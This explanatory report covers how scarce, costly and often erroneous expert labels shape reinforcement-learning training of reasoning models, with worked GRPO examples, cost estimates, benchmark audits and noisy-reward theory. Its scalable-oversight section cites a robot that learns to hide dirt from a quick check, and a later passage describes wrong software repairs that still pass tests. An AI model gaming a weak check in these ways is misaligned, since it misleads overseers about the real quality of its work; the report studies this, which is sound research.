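# Scarce expert labels in the training and oversight of reasoning models, and the choice between more labels and better ones

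## What part do expert labels play in training a reasoning model?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. Developers build such models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. On mathematics and science problems, the score usually depends on whether the final answer matches a label, or reference answer, that the developer already trusts. An expert label is one written or confirmed by someone qualified to solve the problem. For hard problems, such labels are slow and expensive to get.

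*Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models, named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Older methods scored answers with a second model that had learned human preferences; RLVR replaces that model with a simple check of correctness. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used RLVR to train a model called R1-Zero without giving it any human-written reasoning to imitate. The model's accuracy on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

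Human input to each mathematics problem had shrunk to the question and its final answer, often just a number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checking errors, lists freedom from human annotation among the method's attractions. A program can score millions of attempts without human annotation, but somebody had to settle the right answer to each problem first.

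### One training step

Take an easy problem, so that every number can be checked by hand: how many whole numbers from 1 to 1000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5? The label is 400. (Remove the 500 multiples of 2 and the 200 multiples of 5, then add back the 100 multiples of 10, which went out twice.)

The policy, meaning the model in training, makes eight separate attempts. Each complete attempt, including the working and the answer, is called a rollout. Two rollouts reach 400, three reach 300 because they don't add back the multiples of 10, and the other three reach 401, 500 and 600. A checker extracts each final answer, compares it with the label, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

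The common algorithm for turning these rewards into learning is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An earlier algorithm, PPO, needs a second network of about the policy's size to estimate how well an attempt ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

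Here the mean is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. A correct rollout therefore gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (right) | 2 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 300 (wrong, shared) | 3 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 401, 500, 600 (wrong, scattered) | 3 | 0 | −0.58 |

These figures average the squared distances over all eight rollouts, following the convention in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Dividing by seven, as statisticians do when they estimate spread from a sample, would give +1.62 and −0.54.

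The update then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and the text of the others less probable. A rule called clipping usually limits how much a single update can gain by shifting the probability of any piece of text. A penalty usually also discourages drifting away from an earlier copy of the model, though some developers leave it out. In the basic version, every token (a word or part of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a lucky or muddled step on the way to 400 is reinforced as much as a sound one. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, drawing 16 rollouts on each of 32 problems per step.

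The policy never receives the label, which affects training only through the comparison with each rollout's answer. Nothing else in the procedure distinguishes the correct answer, 400, from the incorrect 300. A majority vote among the rollouts would choose 300, three to two. If the label were 300, training would reinforce the three rollouts that made the same mistake.

The rarer success is, the larger the advantage each right rollout gets. If a share p of the rollouts is right, that advantage is √((1 − p)/p). A single success in eight rollouts gets +2.65, while seven successes in eight get +0.38 each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the criticism that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems on which nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail. Some researchers therefore drop the division. When a quarter of the rollouts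 are right, this leaves an advantage of +0.75 for each right one and −0.25 for each wrong one. The drawback is a weaker signal from problems that the policy has only just begun to solve, which may be the most valuable ones.

When all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that the share of problems on which every rollout was right kept growing during training. The researchers therefore kept sampling until each batch held only problems with mixed results. Adding this step, the last of several changes, raised their model's score on the same contest from 42% to 50%. *ReDiPPO* (2026) describes a milder filter, which discards a problem before training if the starting model solves it in all eight attempts.

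A label is worth its cost only on a problem that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails. As the policy improves, the problems that meet this condition get harder, and the easy ones, which almost anyone could label, are the first to stop being useful.

### Label, verdict and reward

Discussions of "noisy rewards" often confuse the label, the verdict and the reward, which can go wrong separately. The label is the stored answer. The verdict is the checker's decision about whether a rollout's answer matches the label. The reward is the number the learning algorithm receives.

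Suppose the label is 1/2 and a rollout answers 0.5. A checker that compares the characters literally will reject the answer even though the label is right and the two values are equal. Now suppose the label is wrong and a rollout gives the same wrong answer. The checker correctly reports a match, and the policy gets a reward for a wrong answer. No improvement to the checker would prevent this, because the error is in the label.

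The reward can also be wrong when the label and the verdict are both correct. Developers cut off rollouts that run too long and, by default, penalise them. *DAPO* treats this penalty as noise, since sound reasoning can lose its reward only because of its length. Leaving the cut-off rollouts out of the update raised the contest score from 30% to 36%. The choice of reward values matters much less. *DAPO* uses +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference, so the example's advantages would still be +1.73 and −0.58.

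Gupta and Joshi identify four places in the loop where errors occur: the labels, the extraction of the answer and the checker's settings, the checker itself, and any access that lets the policy tamper with the checker. The shortage of experts mainly affects label errors.

A reward can be wrong in two ways. It can be given to a wrong answer (a false positive) or withheld from a right one (a false negative). The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that earn the reward, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that don't. Youden's J is 1 minus both rates, which equals the chance that a right answer earns the reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. J is 1 if the reward is always correct and 0 if it doesn't depend on the answer. "Noise rate" is a less precise term because it can mean either the share of labels that are wrong or the share of rewards that are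 wrong, and the two can differ widely.

All of this assumes that the goal is a correct final answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that a developer who cares about valid reasoning would also have to count a correct answer reached by faulty steps as a false positive.

Researchers usually report training results as pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. When the test is short, they average this over many attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. On the example problem, pass@1 is 25%. Two rollouts picked at random from the eight would include a right one 46% of the time, and all eight together certainly do. A model can therefore have a high pass@k on problems that it usually gets wrong, as long as it sometimes produces the right answer.

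### What counts as an expert label

The simplest and most common expert label is a final answer. An expert can also grade a whole proof, or write marking criteria (a rubric) that another person or a model uses to score open-ended work. DeepSeek-AI left proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine. Proof-checking software such as Lean partly solves this by verifying every step mechanically, but someone must still confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Rubrics matter more as developers extend RLVR to medicine and open-ended writing, where the criteria can be badly chosen. Most experiments on label errors and label scarcity use final answers, so their results may not apply to graded proofs or rubrics.

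The level of expertise required varies a good deal. For *FrontierScience* (2026), a test of scientific problem-solving, 42 former olympiad medallists and national team coaches helped write one set of questions, and 45 working scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, helped write another. Training sets rarely draw on people with such qualifications. Many of their labels are answers that contest organisers settled years ago for human competitors and that developers have since collected. These answers cost little to collect, but the supply is finite and includes nothing harder than contest problems.

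Two training sets and four benchmarks (standard tests) recur in the research:

- DAPO-Math holds about 17,000 mathematics problems that the *DAPO* team gathered from the web and official competition pages, partly by hand. A language model reworded questions where necessary so that every answer is a whole number, which makes checking easier.
- DeepScaleR is another set of mathematics problems with answers. In *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model learned more from DeepScaleR combined with a second set than from DAPO's data, though the comparison covered only that one model.
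- BIRD, from Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, pairs 12,751 questions about databases with queries in the database language SQL. Two annotators wrote each query independently, and experts settled the disagreements. The checker runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. Researchers use BIRD for training as well as testing.
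- MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a collection at the level of school competitions.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is the contest behind the scores above. Each paper has only 15 questions, with whole-number answers, so researchers average over repeated runs.
- GPQA, which Rein and Bowman (2023), in *GPQA*, describe with their colleagues, has 448 multiple-choice questions by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Skilled people from outside the field got 34% right after more than half an hour each with the web, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Many studies use only its Diamond subset. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), this consists of the 198 questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not.

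The GPQA result shows why a developer cannot replace the expert with a diligent generalist who has a search engine. About two-thirds of the generalist's labels on questions like these would be wrong.

### Scarce labels as an oversight problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described this problem before reasoning models existed. It considers a designer who knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, but cannot evaluate it often. The paper calls the task of ensuring safe behaviour under that limit scalable oversight. In its example, an office-cleaning robot should be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody has hours to spend on every training run. The designer therefore uses a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may learn to hide the dirt.

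"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes studying a simplified setting in which the learner sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but is judged on all of them. The baseline is to ignore the unlabelled attempts, which, according to the paper, would probably make learning very slow. The challenge is to learn from those attempts too. A developer with 50,000 hard problems and money for 2,000 expert answers faces much the same problem.

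Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) later shifted the emphasis by defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the problem to both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour at all. In this report, scalable oversight means training and evaluating AI systems where accurate human judgement is too costly or too unreliable to apply to every output.

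The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argued that the second strand had crowded out the more important one. Shlegeris sees the central case as one where people could understand any particular action of an AI system if they spent long enough on it, but the system takes far too many actions for that. The budget per action then limits oversight, and a better technique achieves the same quality with less human time. Shlegeris grants that the distinction disappears for actions so subtle that checking one would use up a whole project's budget, but doubts that the first dangerous systems will be that far ahead of their overseers. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) adopts the same reading and traces it to the 2016 definition.

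Labels for hard mathematics problems fit this reading almost perfectly. Each problem has a right answer that a qualified person can find, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. The obstacle is the price of the labels. Mathematics is also easy to experiment on, because a researcher can take problems with known answers, hide or corrupt some of the labels, and measure how much worse the model performs. Such experiments are less informative about questions that no expert could settle at any price.

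Shlegeris asked for careful research on the trade-off between label quality and quantity, and on how it changes as models grow. If larger models learn more from each example, developers of very capable models might do best to buy far fewer labels than developers did in 2024 and pay much more for each.

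## Why are expert-verified answers to hard problems expensive, and how often are they still wrong?

An expert-verified answer to a hard problem is expensive because it takes several people's work, even when the answer is a single number. Someone has to find a qualified person to write or solve the problem, other people have to check the answer independently, and someone has to settle any disagreements. Many errors still get through. Researchers who rechecked three well-known collections of questions found faults in between a quarter and three-fifths of the items.

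Most of the published detail comes from benchmarks, because the trade in training data is largely private. Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to training labels. Their makers probably check answers more carefully than most producers of training data, but they also seek out questions near the limit of what anyone can answer.

### From a question to a confirmed answer

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, organised by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 people at more than 500 institutions, mostly professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, contributed questions, each with an answer and a full written solution. Leading language models then tried every question, and only those the models failed went on to human reviewers. More than 70,000 logged attempts yielded about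 13,000 questions for review. Reviewers with graduate degrees gave each question one to three reviews, and a second round picked the final set. The public questions are about a fifth of those that reached a reviewer, though the organisers also hold back a private set.

The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, or $500,000 in total. That averages $200 per public question, but at least 1,950 of the 2,500 earned their writers no money. Successful contributors could also become co-authors of the paper, an incentive that academics value but a company buying training data can't easily offer. The $200 also leaves out the reviewers' time. Reviewers graded questions against a rubric and helped the writers improve them, which takes much less effort than solving each problem from scratch.

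GPQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark, used a stricter check, in which other specialists answered the questions themselves. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that people who had or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field chose the writer's answer only 65% of the time, or 74% after excluding mistakes the experts recognised in retrospect. So for roughly one answer in three, somebody has to work out whether the writer or the checker made a mistake, or the question was badly worded.

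A developer can avoid those arguments by keeping only the undisputed answers, but then has to pay for the discarded ones too. Only 198 of GPQA's 448 questions reached the Diamond subset, so each surviving label costs about 2.3 times as much as writing and checking one question. (Some of the loss has another cause, since the Diamond rule also drops questions that most non-experts got right.)

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI, reduces expert checking in a different way. Every problem, however abstract, must have an exact answer, so that a program can check every later attempt. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which describes writing problems for the benchmark, says the answer must be a single exact number of some 20 digits or more, which removes the need to check a proof. It contrasts FrontierMath's hundreds of problems with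 First Proof, a project in which mathematicians grade whole proofs written by AI systems, ten problems at a time. For First Proof's second batch, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes two or three referees reading the answers to each problem and choosing among four grades, from essentially flawless to rejected.

### What developers pay

Companies such as Mercor and Surge AI recruit experts and sell their work to AI developers. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. A Mercor job advertisement, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. At that rate, $133 would pay for two to three hours of work.

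Specialists cost more. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* lists a Mercor post at $80 to $90 an hour for designing and reviewing problems about mineral exploration, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. Advertised rates vary widely, though. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* showed one platform advertising $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, and another advertising $24.

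Hourly pay is only part of what a developer spends, since suppliers add a margin and some of the work fails review. Prices for finished tasks are more informative. A task is a prompt and a way of grading the result, which in mathematics is little more than a problem and its label. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter and found broad agreement on $200 to $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare. Developers pay four to five times as much for a task that no competitor can buy.

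If a specialist paid $85 an hour takes four hours to write a problem and its solution, and two others at the same rate take two hours each to solve it independently, the label costs $680 before anyone settles a disagreement. If the share of problems kept matches GPQA Diamond's, the cost per usable label rises to about $1,540. The hours are guesses, but even if they were halved or doubled, a short answer would still cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

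Training on the task also costs money. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate that the computing costs $2,400 per task, assuming five uses of each task, with 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens per use at $15 per million tokens. Their company sells such tasks, so it benefits if developers believe they should spend at least as much on tasks as on computing. The estimate depends heavily on the length of the attempts. At the same price, 16 attempts of 20,000 tokens, which is closer to a contest mathematics problem, would cost under $5 per use. For short problems, an expert's answer can easily cost more than the computing.

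Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that finding experts was easier than managing them. One supplier's founder called quality control the main bottleneck, and a researcher worried about how to stop contractors from using language models to do the work. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a retail specialist working for Mercor who had to write requests that would defeat a chatbot. As the time allowed per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, the specialist turned off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots for help, which the data companies forbid. One worker's account is little evidence of how common this is, but it shows how a buyer can pay for expert judgement and receive a model's output.

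### Why harder problems cost more

The number of people who can judge an answer shrinks quickly as problems get harder. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level mathematics questions, four doctoral students with different specialisms each received about 1,000 candidates and chose the ones they felt familiar enough with to review. They earned $26 per review for judging whether a question was complete and clearly worded, and didn't have to supply or confirm an answer. *Calabi-Yau at 50* describes a question that only experts in analytic and algebraic number theory can understand. A developer who needs two independent checkers for such a question may have very few people to ask.

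Each judgement also takes longer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest several days. At $85 an hour, one independent solution that took three eight-hour days would cost $2,040. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch AI's description of Tier 4, the hardest level, as short-term research projects by professors and postdocs. People also often fail to solve FrontierMath problems. In a competition described in Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the average team solved 19% of a small selection of them, and all the teams together solved 35%. Some correct answers may have been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key that Epoch AI had not yet corrected.

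Having a checker solve a problem without seeing the writer's answer costs the most on the problems where developers most need it. If the checker solves the problem and agrees with the writer, the developer gains some confidence in the label. If the checker gets nowhere, the developer has paid for several hours or days of work and learned only that the problem is hard. The same uncertainty arises when a model fails every attempt, because, as one of Barber and Denain's interviewees explained, the task may be impossible unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer.

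Some answers can't be worked out by reasoning. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail. General anatomy isn't enough to derive the number; someone has to have examined the bird. The benchmark also accepted questions based on unpublished research, which a reviewer can't look up. To confirm a new measurement in chemistry or biology, a checker may have to repeat the experiment, which requires equipment, materials and weeks of waiting that an hourly rate doesn't cover.

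### How often are finished answers wrong?

Three audits re-examined collections whose makers had already taken some care. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, independently reviewed Humanity's Last Exam. Epoch AI revised its own collection, FrontierMath. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, corrected a random sample of training items from BIRD, a collection of database questions, to measure how much its errors harmed training.

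| Collection | Items examined | Corrected | Removed or left unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 1,143 | 689 unsettled |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 135 | 12 removed |
| BIRD (sample) | 600 | 372 | None |

The figures aren't directly comparable, because the auditors counted different things. For Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba sent each item to outside specialists and had several models attempt it eight times. In-house experts then accepted 668 items unchanged. For the rest, two separate teams proposed repairs, and the in-house experts chose or combined them. The 1,143 corrected items include some in which only the written solution was faulty, which doesn't affect a model's score.

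Changes in model scores give a better estimate of how many questions or answers were wrong. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose by 38 percentage points, from 14% to 52%, on items whose question or answer changed, and by 10 points across all the text-only items. Apart from chance variation, the unchanged items can't have contributed to the overall rise, so the changed ones must make up about 10/38, or 26%, of the total. The same calculation for the six other models in the comparison gives between 24% and 29%. So roughly a quarter of the benchmark had a question or an answer that needed changing, in addition to the items that nobody could settle.

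One of these errors may have happened because the question's writer knew the subject too well. The question was about a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the share of pieces accepted when the two models are the same. The answer key had "less than 1", because slight numerical differences between chips' calculations might cause an occasional rejection. The auditors changed the answer to exactly 1 because the question was about the method, not the hardware.

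Errors were easier to prove in some subjects than in others. Among the mathematics items that failed the first inspection, the auditors found 60% of the answers right and 37% wrong, leaving very few undecided. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers and left about two-thirds to three-quarters undecided. The auditors used the models' answers as evidence, which may have biased some corrections towards the answers that models tend to produce, although experts made the final decisions.

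Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath also began with an AI-assisted review, which flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After a human review, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the 300 problems in the three lower tiers, it corrected 123 and removed 5. Of the 50 in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7. The overall error rates were similar, at 43% and 38%, but Epoch AI removed 14% of the hardest problems and less than 2% of the others, which suggests that mistakes in research-level problems are much harder to repair.

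Errors at this rate also distort measurements of what models can do. *AI co-mathematician* reports that a Google system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems in a blind test that Epoch AI ran shortly before the revision.

 With faults in 19 of the tier's 50 problems, some of its "wrong" answers may have been right.

Benchmark makers often raise the share of wrong answers further when they select hard questions by discarding those that models can solve. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answers in the key. Models solve 800 of the 950 sound questions, so the organisers discard those and keep 150. But nearly all of the 50 faulty questions survive, because a model that solves one correctly won't match the key. The share of questions with wrong answers rises from 5% of the submissions to about 25% of the finished set. These numbers are invented, but the effect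 is general, and it also occurs when a developer drops every training problem that the current model can solve.

BIRD's problems are much easier than those in the other two collections, and each query had two independent annotators. Zhu and Kang nevertheless found that 372 of their 600 sampled items, or 62%, needed correction. The margin of error is about four percentage points either way, and earlier studies had also put the share above half. For each item, one researcher proposed a correction and a second checked it, and they repeated this until the check succeeded. A third researcher settled the only two disagreements. Having so few disagreements suggests that most of the errors were obvious once someone looked, though a person who checks a proposed correction is less independent than one who works from scratch. Much of the difficulty comes from the task itself, because everyday questions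 are ambiguous and the right query depends on what the database contains.

Other collections have lower but still substantial error rates. Gupta and Joshi cite studies that found wrong references for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, where people marked individual steps of mathematical reasoning as right or wrong. Such step-by-step labels are especially laborious to produce. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *FindTheFlaws* that because these labels are expensive, most oversight researchers have tested only whether a judge reaches the right verdict, not whether the judge found the actual mistake.

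### Right answers that checkers reject

A correct label can still produce a wrong reward if the checker fails to recognise a matching answer. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and most of these had been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. The false negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that are rejected, can be much lower. For example, if 850 of 1,000 responses are right, and a checker rejects a tenth of the right ones and all of the wrong ones, then 85 of its 235 rejections, or 36%, are mistakes.

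Checkers that follow fixed rules rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject some right ones. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, and they accept between 86% and 93% of right answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of right answers, since a chemical can have several names and a quantity can be given in several units. Small configuration choices also make a large difference. When researchers rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms, four common set-ups accepted between 54% and 95% of them. One set-up also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

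A language model can recognise more varied wording than a rule-based checker, but it makes other mistakes. On MATH-500, one study found that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving a Youden's J of about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. Checkers trained for the purpose do better. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several on nearly 4,000 university-level and competition questions, and the best reached 96% accuracy in chemistry and 89% in biology. To establish the correct verdicts, two annotators and a reviewer judged whether each response matched the reference answer, and a further team settled disputes.

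Label errors and checker errors can also be hard to tell apart. Zhu and Kang began one experiment with mathematics answers that earlier researchers had marked wrong, and found that 16.4% were right. Some of the problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one; in other cases, the checker had treated two equal expressions as different. Better software can permanently fix the checker's errors, but completing the key requires going back to each problem to find the missing answers. Zhu and Kang used a language model for most of that work.

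### Formal proof as a substitute for the expert

In mathematics, the proof-checking program Lean can replace an expert's judgement of a solution. Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If it accepts the proof, the theorem as written is true, regardless of the proof's length or who or what produced it. Once a developer has a correct formal statement, Lean can check any number of attempts to prove it at almost no cost.

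Proofs that a computer can check could reduce the need for expert review. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...". About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project (November 2026), in "...and the proof is checked in Lean". At First Proof's rate of two or three referees per paper, the roughly 400 papers without such code would need about 800 to 1,200 expert reports.

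Lean certifies only the formal statement, which can differ from the original problem in ways that are easy to miss. If a user declares 3 and 5 as natural numbers, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, because natural numbers have no negative values. A careless choice of type can therefore make a theorem about differences trivial or false. A statement can also assume conditions that nothing satisfies, in which case any conclusion follows and the proof is worthless. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, including statements of this kind and others that cannot be proved. The auditors had mechanical proof of 398 of the 4,833 issues.

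An expert therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This usually takes far less time than checking a long proof, but the expert must know both the mathematics and the formal language. Developers can have a model do the translation, but this is somewhat less reliable. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that works without a label by translating answers into formal statements and then trying to prove them. Its precision is 84.5%, so more than 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong, compared with under 1% for a rule-based checker that has a trusted label.

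Programming has a partial equivalent in automated tests, which run the code and compare the results with what the programmer expected, but they cover only the cases that someone thought to include. For 28.5% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests.

Most of science has nothing comparable, because its answers don't follow from axioms. A formal derivation can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the premises have to come from observation or from a judgement about which theory applies. Zhai and colleagues corrected a physics question about excitons, which are bound pairs of charges in a material. The writer had confused three related energies and so got a negative value for a quantity that has to be positive. Software could have checked the arithmetic,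 but recognizing which energy belonged in the formula would have taken a physicist. The hummingbird question involves no derivation, so its label depends on observation.

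## What does a wrong label do during training?

A wrong label makes the wrong answer more common if the policy sometimes gives that answer during training; if it never does, the policy learns nothing from the problem. Over a whole training set, the outcome also depends on how much the correct labels offset the wrong ones, and on whether the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

### Two wrong labels for one problem

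In the counting problem from the first section, the right answer is 400. Suppose the label is 300, because the annotator forgot to add back the multiples of 10, as three of the eight rollouts did. Or suppose it is 450, perhaps through a copying error, and no rollout gives that answer. The advantages are:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Label 400 (right) | Label 300 | Label 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
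| 400 | 2 | +1.73 | −0.77 | 0 |
| 300 | 3 | −0.58 | +1.29 | 0 |
| 401, 500, 600 | 3 | −0.58 | −0.77 | 0 |

With the label 300, the mean reward is 3/8 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the three rollouts that share the annotator's mistake each get an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484, or +1.29. The correct rollouts get −0.77, the same as those with other wrong answers. With the label 450, every reward and advantage is 0, so the computing time used for the eight rollouts is wasted.

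Yang and colleagues call a wrong label active if the policy can produce it and inactive otherwise. Their formal definition of an inactive label requires a probability of exactly zero, but a language model gives almost any answer some tiny probability, so in practice the difference is one of degree. If the policy has a 1% chance of producing the wrong label in each rollout, that answer appears in about 8% of groups of eight and has a 55% chance of appearing at least once over ten passes through the data. When it appears, it is usually the only answer in its group that matches the label, which gives it an advantage of +2.65. A label can also become active later as the policy changes.

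In supervised learning, by contrast, training directly raises the probability of the labelled answer, even if the model would never have produced it. With the standard loss, the upward push on that answer's score is 1 minus its current probability, so the push is strongest for the labels the model gives the lowest probability. A wrong label with a probability of one in a thousand gets a push of 0.999, whereas in RLVR with eight rollouts, 99.2% of groups won't contain that answer.

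This difference also undermines some older remedies for wrong labels. One keeps the examples with the lowest loss, on the theory that a model fits correct labels first. In RLVR, a low loss often means only that all the rollouts succeeded or all failed. When Yang and colleagues tried this remedy with half the labels wrong and active, their model's average score on six mathematics tests fell from 35.5% to 18.1%.

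They also compared active and inactive labels by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 800 problems from DAPO-Math. The inactive labels were strings that the model was unlikely to write, and the active ones were wrong answers it had just given. With 10% of the labels wrong, the model averaged 44.5% with inactive errors and 38.2% with active ones. With 90% wrong, the scores were 36.2% and 21.7%, the second of which is below the model's 24.8% before training. Between those extremes, the two differed by less than two points. The active condition is harsher than real annotation, because an annotator's mistakes don't change to match the model's current errors.

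Inactive labels can also do harm. Zhu and Kang labelled every problem with a random whole number from 1 to 1000, which a policy should rarely match, and the model ended up less accurate than before training. A plausible explanation is that only accidental matches earned rewards. With 16 rollouts per problem, a lone match would have had an advantage of +3.87, and there were no correct labels to counteract it.

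### Random errors and Youden's J

To predict what happens over many steps, it helps to start with errors that are simpler than wrong labels. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a reward that is wrong at random. The false positive rate f and the false negative rate n are the same whatever the answer happens to be, and Youden's J is 1 − f − n. If p is the share of the policy's answers to a problem that are wrong, the derivation goes as follows:

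- A right answer earns 1 − n on average and a wrong answer earns f. The difference between them is J.
- The average reward over all answers is q = (1 − p)(1 − n) + pf, which simplifies to 1 − n − Jp.
- Every reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
- Subtracting q and dividing by σ gives a right answer an expected advantage of Jp/σ, and a wrong answer −J(1 − p)/σ.

The gap between right and wrong answers is therefore J/σ. With the correct label, the counting problem has J = 1 and σ = 0.433, so the gap is 2.31, which matches the difference between +1.73 and −0.58 in the table.

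Since σ is positive, the sign of J decides the direction of training. If J is above 0, right answers become more common. If it is 0, training has no consistent direction and the policy drifts at random. If it is below 0, wrong answers take over, which researchers call collapse. For a policy with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, Rad and colleagues describe the change over time as:

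dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

The left side is the rate at which the share of wrong answers changes. On the right, η is the size of each training step and J/σ is the advantage gap. The factor p(1 − p) appears twice. One comes from the update, which compares right answers with wrong ones and so is strongest when the policy produces plenty of both. The other arises because a given change in the model's internal scores moves a probability near 50% much further than one near 0% or 100%.

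If f is 0.2 and n is 0.1 in the counting problem, where p = 0.75, then J is 0.7, q is 0.375, σ is 0.484, and the gap is 1.45 instead of 2.31. With η set to 0.1, one step lowers the share of wrong answers by 0.0051, compared with 0.0081 under a perfect reward. Solving the equation shows that the share falls from 75% to 25% in about 67 steps instead of 46. Random errors make training take roughly 1/J times as long but, as Rad and colleagues conclude, don't change where the policy ends up.

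They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, which they then flipped at random at chosen rates. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight rollouts per problem. The model's pass@1 was about 12.8% before training.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Pass@1 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
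| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The direction of change fits the theory at every value of J. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about "fate", because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether those runs were only improving more slowly or would have leveled off at a lower performance.

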